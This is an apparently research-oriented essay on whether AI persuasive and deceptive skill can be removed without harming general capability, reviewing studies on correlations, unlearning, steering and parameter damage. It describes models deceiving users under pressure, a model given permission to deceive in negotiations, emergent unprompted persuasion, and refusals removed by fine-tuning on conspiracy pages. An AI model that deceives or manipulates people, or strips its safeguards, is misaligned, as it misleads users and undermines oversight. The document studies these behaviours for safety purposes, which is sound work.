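Even a correlation of 0.9 between persuasion and a general benchmark score would not show that one depends on the other. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so any two abilities that have improved over time will correlate.

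Suppose that persuasive skill and maths each correlate at 0.9 with release date and have nothing else in common. On a standardised scale, each skill is then 0.9 times the date plus a remainder, and the two remainders are unrelated. The only thing that links the skills is the date, so their correlation is

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

A researcher who saw only the two skills would find a strong link, although nothing about being good at maths makes a model persuasive.

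A partial correlation removes the effect of a third variable such as the date. If the two skills correlate at *r*, and each correlates at 0.9 with the date, the formula is

(*r* − 0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.9²) = (*r* − 0.81) ÷ 0.19

The partial correlation is 0 when *r* is 0.81, about 0.47 when *r* is 0.90, and about −0.58 when *r* is 0.70, so a small error in *r* changes it a lot. For 15 models with a measured *r* of 0.81, the usual 95% confidence interval for *r* runs from about 0.51 to 0.93, so the partial correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to clearly positive.

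Release date is a proxy for everything that developers changed over the years, including compute, training text and post-training. If greater general capability makes models more persuasive, controlling for release date also removes much of that effect. The true strength of the relationship may therefore lie between the raw and partial correlations.

Dementaviciute and colleagues used the same method to control for general capability when comparing persuasion tests. The correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to −0.01, so IFEval and MMLU-Pro accounted for almost all of what the two tests shared. This result is equally consistent with persuasion drawing on general competence and with the best-funded developers improving everything at once.

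Another problem is that models from one family are not independent data points. Developers reuse training text, designs and post-training methods, so related models tend to share strengths. Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models came from eight developers, and eight of the models were different sizes of Qwen1.5.

A standard correction for grouped data shows how much this can matter. Suppose 12 models come from three families of four, and 90% of the variation in both persuasion and the general score lies between the families. The 12 models then provide about as much information as

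12 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 3.5

independent ones. A company's habits can also produce a correlation on their own. Claude models have tended to be strong at coding and were the most persuasive in the American experiments, so a study with many Claude models might find that coding goes with persuasion when both come from Anthropic's training.

Ren and colleagues could estimate training compute for only 21 of the 26 chat models, and errors in those estimates add to the uncertainty. Random errors make a correlation look weaker than it is. If 80% of the variation in the estimates reflects real differences in compute, a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as about 0.9 × √0.8 ≈ 0.80. Errors that aren't random can make it look weaker or stronger. For example, guessing a model's undisclosed compute from its performance would itself create a correlation between the two.

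### Comparisons that avoid these problems

One solution is to hold post-training constant, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their open models in the British experiments. This design can show that scale raises persuasion, but because larger models are better at almost everything, it can't show which of the other improvements is responsible.

Another approach is to compare checkpoints, copies of one model saved at different points in training, so that the design and developer stay the same. If a model's theory-of-mind score kept rising after its general score had levelled off, the two abilities would be at least partly separate. If both rose together, the result would be harder to interpret, because more training improves many skills at once. Comparing a model before and after a short round of targeted training is more informative, because it can show one skill rising while others barely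 change, as happened with theory of mind in the experiments by Lu and colleagues.

Researchers can also test whether one social skill predicts another better than general ability does. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) sets out such a test for theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words). If the two share a mechanism, a model's theory-of-mind score should predict its pragmatic score better than its general language ability does. The same design would work for persuasion and deception, but it needs a good measure of general ability. If the measure is noisy, a social skill can look like the better predictor only because its score also reflects general ability that the measure missed.

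The most direct comparison is between models with equal general scores, because any difference in persuasion between them must come from something the general score doesn't capture, such as post-training. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 have nearly equal Arena ratings in Yue and colleagues' data (1462 and 1468), but only Kimi K2.6 was among the four most manipulative models. To compare skill this way, researchers would need pairs matched on a combined benchmark score, instructions that both models follow, and human listeners.

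## Can the skills be raised or removed without changing general capability?

Researchers can change a single skill in one model and see how that affects its other skills, rather than comparing different models. The inseparability claim is only about removing skills, so raising persuasive or deceptive skill on its own would not disprove it.

### The argument, step by step

The case for inseparable persuasive skill has three steps:

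1. To persuade someone, a model needs knowledge of the subject, fluent writing and some idea of what the listener believes.
2. A model needs the same things to teach honestly, negotiate a contract or care for a worried patient.
3. Removing these ingredients would therefore damage the useful skills too.

The survey *AI Deception* similarly argues that deception requires abilities a useful AI agent also needs: perceiving the world and itself, planning, and carrying out its plan. It concludes that removing deception would damage a model's intelligence, but doesn't test this. For capabilities, it recommends giving a system only the tools it needs and adding safety checks before risky actions. These measures limit what a skilled deceiver can do but don't reduce its skill.

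The evidence for the first step is strong for knowledge and writing. GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories much less when it had to argue without evidence, and models that often wrote garbled or off-topic messages had no measurable effect on readers. Understanding the listener seems to matter less. None of the 41 open models that Trott and colleagues tested tracked beliefs as well as people did, yet open models of similar size wrote political messages that were about as persuasive as those written by people.

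Persuasion seems hard to separate from general capability because it relies on facts and clear prose, which are among the most general abilities a model has. Deception probably relies more on theory of mind, which would be easier to target if it were a separate part of the model. But *On Emergent Social World Models* reports evidence that theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning are integrated in language models.

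The second step is also plausible, although tutoring and persuasion share only some skills. A tutor has to know the subject, explain it clearly and notice what the student has misunderstood. A persuader also has to select the facts that favour one side and keep steering the conversation towards it.

The third step is the weakest. A skill includes knowing how to combine its ingredients, and a developer might be able to delete that knowledge while leaving the ingredients, and other skills that use them, intact. A defender of the inseparability claim can reply that if the ingredients remain, a user may be able to rebuild the skill with a good prompt or a little training. In the British experiments, a short instruction to supply facts made models 27% more persuasive.

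### Training a small model to persuade

Several experiments have raised one of these skills in a weak model. A reward model made the smallest Llama in the British experiments about 50% more persuasive, and Qwen won far more contracts after it rewrote its own instructions with permission to deceive. Dalmiere and colleagues trained a model directly, in three stages, and measured how much each stage added.

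They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that another developer had altered to refuse fewer requests, but it still refused to make texts more persuasive. They first trained it on pages from conspiracy websites, which overcame the remaining refusals. Next, they used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate arguments from Anthropic's 2024 persuasion study. Finally, they used preference optimization to train it to favour the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim. In each pair, one argument had shifted readers over two points further than the other.

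The team then randomly assigned 835 American adults to five groups. Everyone rated their agreement with ten statements, such as that the penny should stay in circulation, before and after reading a text about each. The control group's texts only stated the position. These are the average changes in agreement, in points on the rating scale:

| Text | People | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral statement | 156 | 0.056 |
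| Llama after conspiracy training | 164 | 0.103 |
| Llama after conspiracy and persuasion training | 175 | 0.178 |
| Llama after all three stages | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Persuasion training increased the change in people's ratings by 73%, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The control group's ratings also rose by 0.056 points. After subtracting that rise from the changes with and without training, the trained model's effect is about 2.6 times the untrained model's. The 0.30 figure is larger than it would be in most other studies because each person's score is an average over ten issues, which varies less than a single answer.

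Preference optimization added only 0.03 standard deviations. With about 175 people in each group, the interval runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so the experiment could have missed a useful gain. The third stage also reused data from the second, so there may have been little left to learn.

In the British experiments, by contrast, imitation hardly helped, possibly because those models could already argue competently, while this one had just been trained on conspiracy pages. This model's lead over GPT-4 is also hard to interpret, because GPT-4's texts did no better here than a bare statement of the position, although GPT-4 has clearly changed people's opinions in most other experiments.

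Dalmiere and colleagues reported no general benchmark results. Their only quality check was having another model, DeepSeek-V3, label sample outputs as coherent or gibberish, and they used the labels to choose the training settings. A model could lose much of its ability in mathematics and still pass. The study therefore shows that training can raise a small model's persuasive skill, but not that its other abilities stayed the same.

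A British experiment used a reward model without changing Llama's parameters, so Llama's own general capability could not have changed. Lu and colleagues raised small models' theory-of-mind scores by around 60 points, and the models' scores on school maths problems barely changed.

Other work suggests the same, but it did not test human listeners. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made even relatively small models much more persuasive in simulations. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), preference optimization taught models to choose a persuasion strategy that suited the context, which made them better at persuading other models. Success with simulated listeners may not carry over to people.

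Persuasion training can also make a model more willing to persuade. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the same Anthropic arguments, minus 280 that used false claims. They then gave it simulated users who doubted various claims, without telling it to persuade anyone. It tried to change the user's mind on 59% of conspiracy claims, up from 23% before the training. For openly harmful claims, the share rose from 0% to 4%, although the training arguments were all on harmless topics.

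### Refusal training

The most common way to limit a skill is to train the model to refuse certain requests. This changes what the model will do, but there is good evidence that the skill remains. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) describes further training that left a model with few refusals but "similar response quality and persuasiveness" to the original. When GPT-5.6 Sol did agree to support a false claim in the automated persuasion tests, it succeeded more often than most other models.

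Refusals can still reduce harm when a company runs the model on its own computers, because users can't retrain it. They offer much less protection when a developer releases the parameters, because anyone with modest computing power can then train the refusals away.

### Unlearning deception

Machine unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget something. Researchers have mostly used it on facts, such as private information or hazardous knowledge. It is hard to see how it would work on persuasion, because there is no separate set of persuasive facts to delete. For example, a chatbot that uses figures on hospital waiting times to sway a voter needs the same figures to answer a journalist's question.

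Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tried to remove a deceptive behaviour instead. In their example, the model has learned that Concorde was assembled in Filton, but agrees with a user's wrong guess when instructed to please the user. They aim to stop the model from giving the false answer without removing the fact.

Researchers worked with two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek R1. They asked each model the same questions with and without pressure to deceive, and kept the cases in which it answered truthfully without pressure and falsely with it. Each case therefore paired a deceptive answer with an honest one from the same model.

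One method, which the paper calls counterfactual distillation, trains the model to give its own neutral answer under pressure. Because the neutral reasoning never mentions the pressure, the model also learns to ignore its instructions. Tang and Khanna's alternative, PACT, begins the reasoning in each training example with a short note in which the model recognises the pressure and decides not to let it change the answer. The model also practises following legitimate instructions, such as formatting rules, playing a character and keeping a secret.

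| Measure | QwQ before | QwQ, distillation | QwQ, PACT | R1 before | R1, distillation | R1, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers under pressure | 66.6% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 50.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Secrets kept, out of 30 | 27 | 2 | 28 | 28 | 2 | 25 |
| Harmless instructions followed | 94.2% | 74.8% | 93.6% | 82.4% | 54.8% | 81.4% |
| Change in school maths score (points) | | +4.0 | −3.7 | | −0.6 | 0.0 |
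| Change in general knowledge score (points) | | +0.7 | −0.7 | | +1.0 | −0.3 |

Distillation almost eliminated the deception, and neither benchmark score fell by more than 0.6 points. But a model that had kept 27 of 30 secrets kept only 2 after distillation. The benchmarks didn't detect that the model had stopped following special instructions, because their maths and knowledge questions included none. A third method, which trained the models against the deceptive answer without supplying a replacement, left a quarter of R1's answers deceptive.

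PACT removed nearly as much deception and kept the useful behaviour, which is the best evidence so far that training can nearly eliminate deceptive behaviour with little loss of general capability. But it removed a tendency to deceive under certain kinds of pressure. That deception took little skill, since agreeing with a user's mistake requires no planning and nobody tested whether the user believed the answer. A model that can still hide a surprise party from the guest of honour can also still conceal information. The counterfactual distillation models could still argue an assigned side and play a part in games and fiction.

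The change was also shallow. Tang and Khanna gave the PACT models ten more training steps on the deceptive answers the models had unlearned. The share of answers that an automatic check flagged as deceptive rose from 2.9% to 59.3% in QwQ and from 6.8% to 78.6% in R1. Training on examples from questions the models had never seen worked about as well. The same ten steps made the original models answer deceptively on only 44% and 31% of the questions they had previously answered without deception. The unlearned models seem to have kept the behaviour in an easily reactivated form.

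Some kinds of further training, such as a hundred steps on honest answers to related questions, had little effect on the distilled models' deception rates. The team also made the distilled models more resistant to the retraining attack by simulating it during unlearning. After ten steps of the real attack, the automatic check flagged only 4.0% of QwQ's answers and 10.7% of R1's. But 25 examples were enough to overcome this protection in QwQ. The protected models were also even less responsive to their instructions.

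### Steering a model's internal activity

Researchers can steer a model without retraining it by changing its internal activity while it runs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues did this with their "think" vector, which improved answers on one kind of belief story and worsened them on the other.

Steering seems to work better on a model's manner than on what it knows or can do. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering was slightly better than prompting at giving a model a requested personality trait (average scores of 90.8 and 87.9), but much worse at making it imitate a public figure, which takes specific knowledge (51.4 and 89.1). If persuasive skill is largely knowledge and the ability to use it, steering is unlikely to control that skill precisely. Even on behaviours, the effects of steering vary a lot and can be the opposite of those intended, according to *Understanding (Un)Reliability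 of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025).

Chang and colleagues tried steering Qwen2.5 with four vectors before turning to fine-tuning. Three represented personalities that were evil, flattering or prone to making things up. They built the fourth from 36 pairs of examples in which a model did or didn't try to persuade. These pairs came from the test itself, which should have given that vector an advantage. None of the four reliably made the model try to persuade more often. The experiment measured attempts rather than success and aimed to increase them, so it can't show whether steering could remove persuasive skill.

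### Disturbing the parameters behind theory of mind

A more drastic method is to find the parameters that a skill depends on and damage them. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this for theory of mind in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*. They estimated how much a small change to each parameter would increase a model's errors on belief stories. They then took the most sensitive parameters, excluded any that also mattered for predicting ordinary text, and replaced each remaining one with the average value of the parameters around it.

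Damaging a selected set of parameters, never more than one in 20,000, sharply lowered the models' scores. Across eight kinds of story, some with true beliefs and some with false ones, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 66.9% to 43.4% and Llama 3 8B from 61.7% to 49.0%. Damaging the same number of randomly chosen parameters had almost no effect.

The damage affected more than one social skill. The damaged models were also worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, and most scored lower on the MMLU knowledge test. They became worse at predicting ordinary text, too. Wu and colleagues describe that loss as marginal, but for both of these models the standard measure of error rose by about a fifth.

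The explanation is that the sensitive parameters help the models keep track of word order. Most current models do this with rotary position embedding, which represents each token's position as a rotation inside the network. Damaging the parameters disrupted this system and caused the models to attend to the wrong words. A reader who loses track of the order of events will do badly on a story about who saw the wine being moved, without having lost a special ability to understand minds. Jamba, a model that doesn't use rotary position embedding, got slightly better at the stories after the same treatment.

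The results fit less well with the more social reading in a news release from Stevens Institute of Technology, where two of the researchers work, which says that models use these patterns to form internal "beliefs". In the post-trained version of Qwen2.5, the damage left the average score almost unchanged. Accuracy rose from 18.5% to 54.5% on one kind of false-belief story and fell from 77% to 40% on matching stories in which the character learns the truth. The damage shifted the model's guesses but did not clearly impair its belief tracking.

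The method also exaggerates the effect somewhat, because Wu and colleagues tried 25 amounts of damage for each model and reported the one that lowered the theory-of-mind score most.

Overall, the study supports the claim that these skills can't be separated from general capability, because an attempt to damage theory of mind harmed more basic abilities too. But scores on high-school mathematics and general facts fell less than scores on logical fallacies and moral scenarios, and some rose. A gentler method might therefore separate the skills further. Overwriting parameters with an average is a very crude intervention, and its failure to isolate theory of mind doesn't show that no other method could.

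No published study appears to have removed persuasive skill from a model while keeping its general scores. The closest attempts changed how often a model deceives or damaged the model's theory of mind, and none measured the effect on human listeners afterwards.

### A ceiling for listeners and a floor for models

A strong objection to the idea that persuasion keeps rising with capability is that people may be willing to change their minds only so far. Once models reach that limit, further gains in mathematics or programming would not make them more persuasive. The contests with expert humans suggested one such limit, because people can read only so many facts in a conversation.

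The topic may also limit how far opinions shift. In the experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues, opinions on statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico shifted by 0.225 points on average, while opinions on whether social media makes people stupid shifted by only 0.017. They suggest that people hold firmer views on things they meet every day. The data don't establish a ceiling, because the averages include the neutral texts. The differences between topics also varied with the model, so the listeners weren't the only cause of those differences.

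A ceiling on persuasion would weaken its link with capability among the best models, but it wouldn't make the skill any easier to remove. A model at the ceiling could still depend on the same knowledge and fluency that it uses for everything else. A ceiling could even mislead developers trying to remove the skill, because a model with more ability than it needs to reach the ceiling could lose much of that ability before listeners responded any differently.

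Some attempts to raise persuasion have succeeded, but those who think the skill is inseparable from general capability can reasonably reply that every add-on still needs a competent model underneath. A reward model can only choose among the replies it is given, so if all 12 are off-topic, its choice will be too. Imitating good arguments also requires a model that can write coherent paragraphs.

Persuasion requires some general competence, but not much. A 7-billion-parameter model with light post-training could already write messages about as persuasive as human ones, and the add-ons for raising persuasiveness worked on models of about that size. A model therefore seems to need a minimum level of general capability. Above that level, developers can change persuasiveness a good deal through training and prompts. This fits the evidence on raising the skill, but it doesn't show whether the skill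 could be removed from a model well above the minimum.

### An experiment that could refute the claim

A decisive test would start with four copies of one capable open model. Researchers would train the first to lose its persuasive skill, using a method like PACT that protects related useful behaviour. They would give the second the same amount of training on unrelated material, in case extra training itself weakens a model. They would leave the third unchanged and train the fourth only to refuse requests to persuade, so that they could compare a model that has the skill but doesn't use it with one that has lost it.

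They would then tell every copy to persuade people, and would measure the effect on those people's opinions. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 20 points after adjusting for each person's starting opinion, measuring the difference between two copies to within 1.5 points would take about 1,400 people per group. That is well within the scale of the British experiments.

Next, the researchers would have to rule out that the treated copy was just unwilling to persuade. They could briefly train every copy to comply with requests, then give each some practice in persuasion and track how quickly it improved. If the treated copy recovered within a few steps, as Tang and Khanna's models did, it had probably kept the skill. If it learned no faster than a comparable model that had never been good at persuasion, it had probably lost the skill.

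They would also have to decide what counts as general capability. If it includes teaching, negotiating and reassuring patients, the inseparability claim is nearly true by definition, since those jobs involve honest persuasion. It would be fairest to report results separately for unrelated work, such as mathematics and programming, and for the useful skills closest to persuasion. Tang and Khanna's secret-keeping test shows why both are necessary. The benchmarks should also be large. Tang and Khanna used 300 questions for each benchmark, and at that size a score of 85% has a margin of error of about four points, enough to hide a real loss.

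Among the open models in the British experiments, persuasive effect rose by 1.83pp with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a copy treated to make it 5pp less persuasive would match the persuasiveness expected of a model with about 540 times less compute (10^(5 ÷ 1.83)), which would normally do far worse on general benchmarks. If the treated copy kept its benchmark scores and didn't recover the 5pp with a little practice, the inseparability claim would be false for persuasion.

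If one method fails to remove persuasion skill without lowering general capability, another might still work. For example, developers could leave campaign speeches, advertisements and debate transcripts out of the pre-training text so that the model never learns the skill. The claim that the skill can't be removed separately would be convincing only if several quite different methods all lowered persuasion and general scores together.

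Deception would need its own version of the experiment, in which people question the model and can catch it lying. The researchers would have to tell each copy to lie, confirm that it can give the true answer, and count how many people believe the falsehood afterward.
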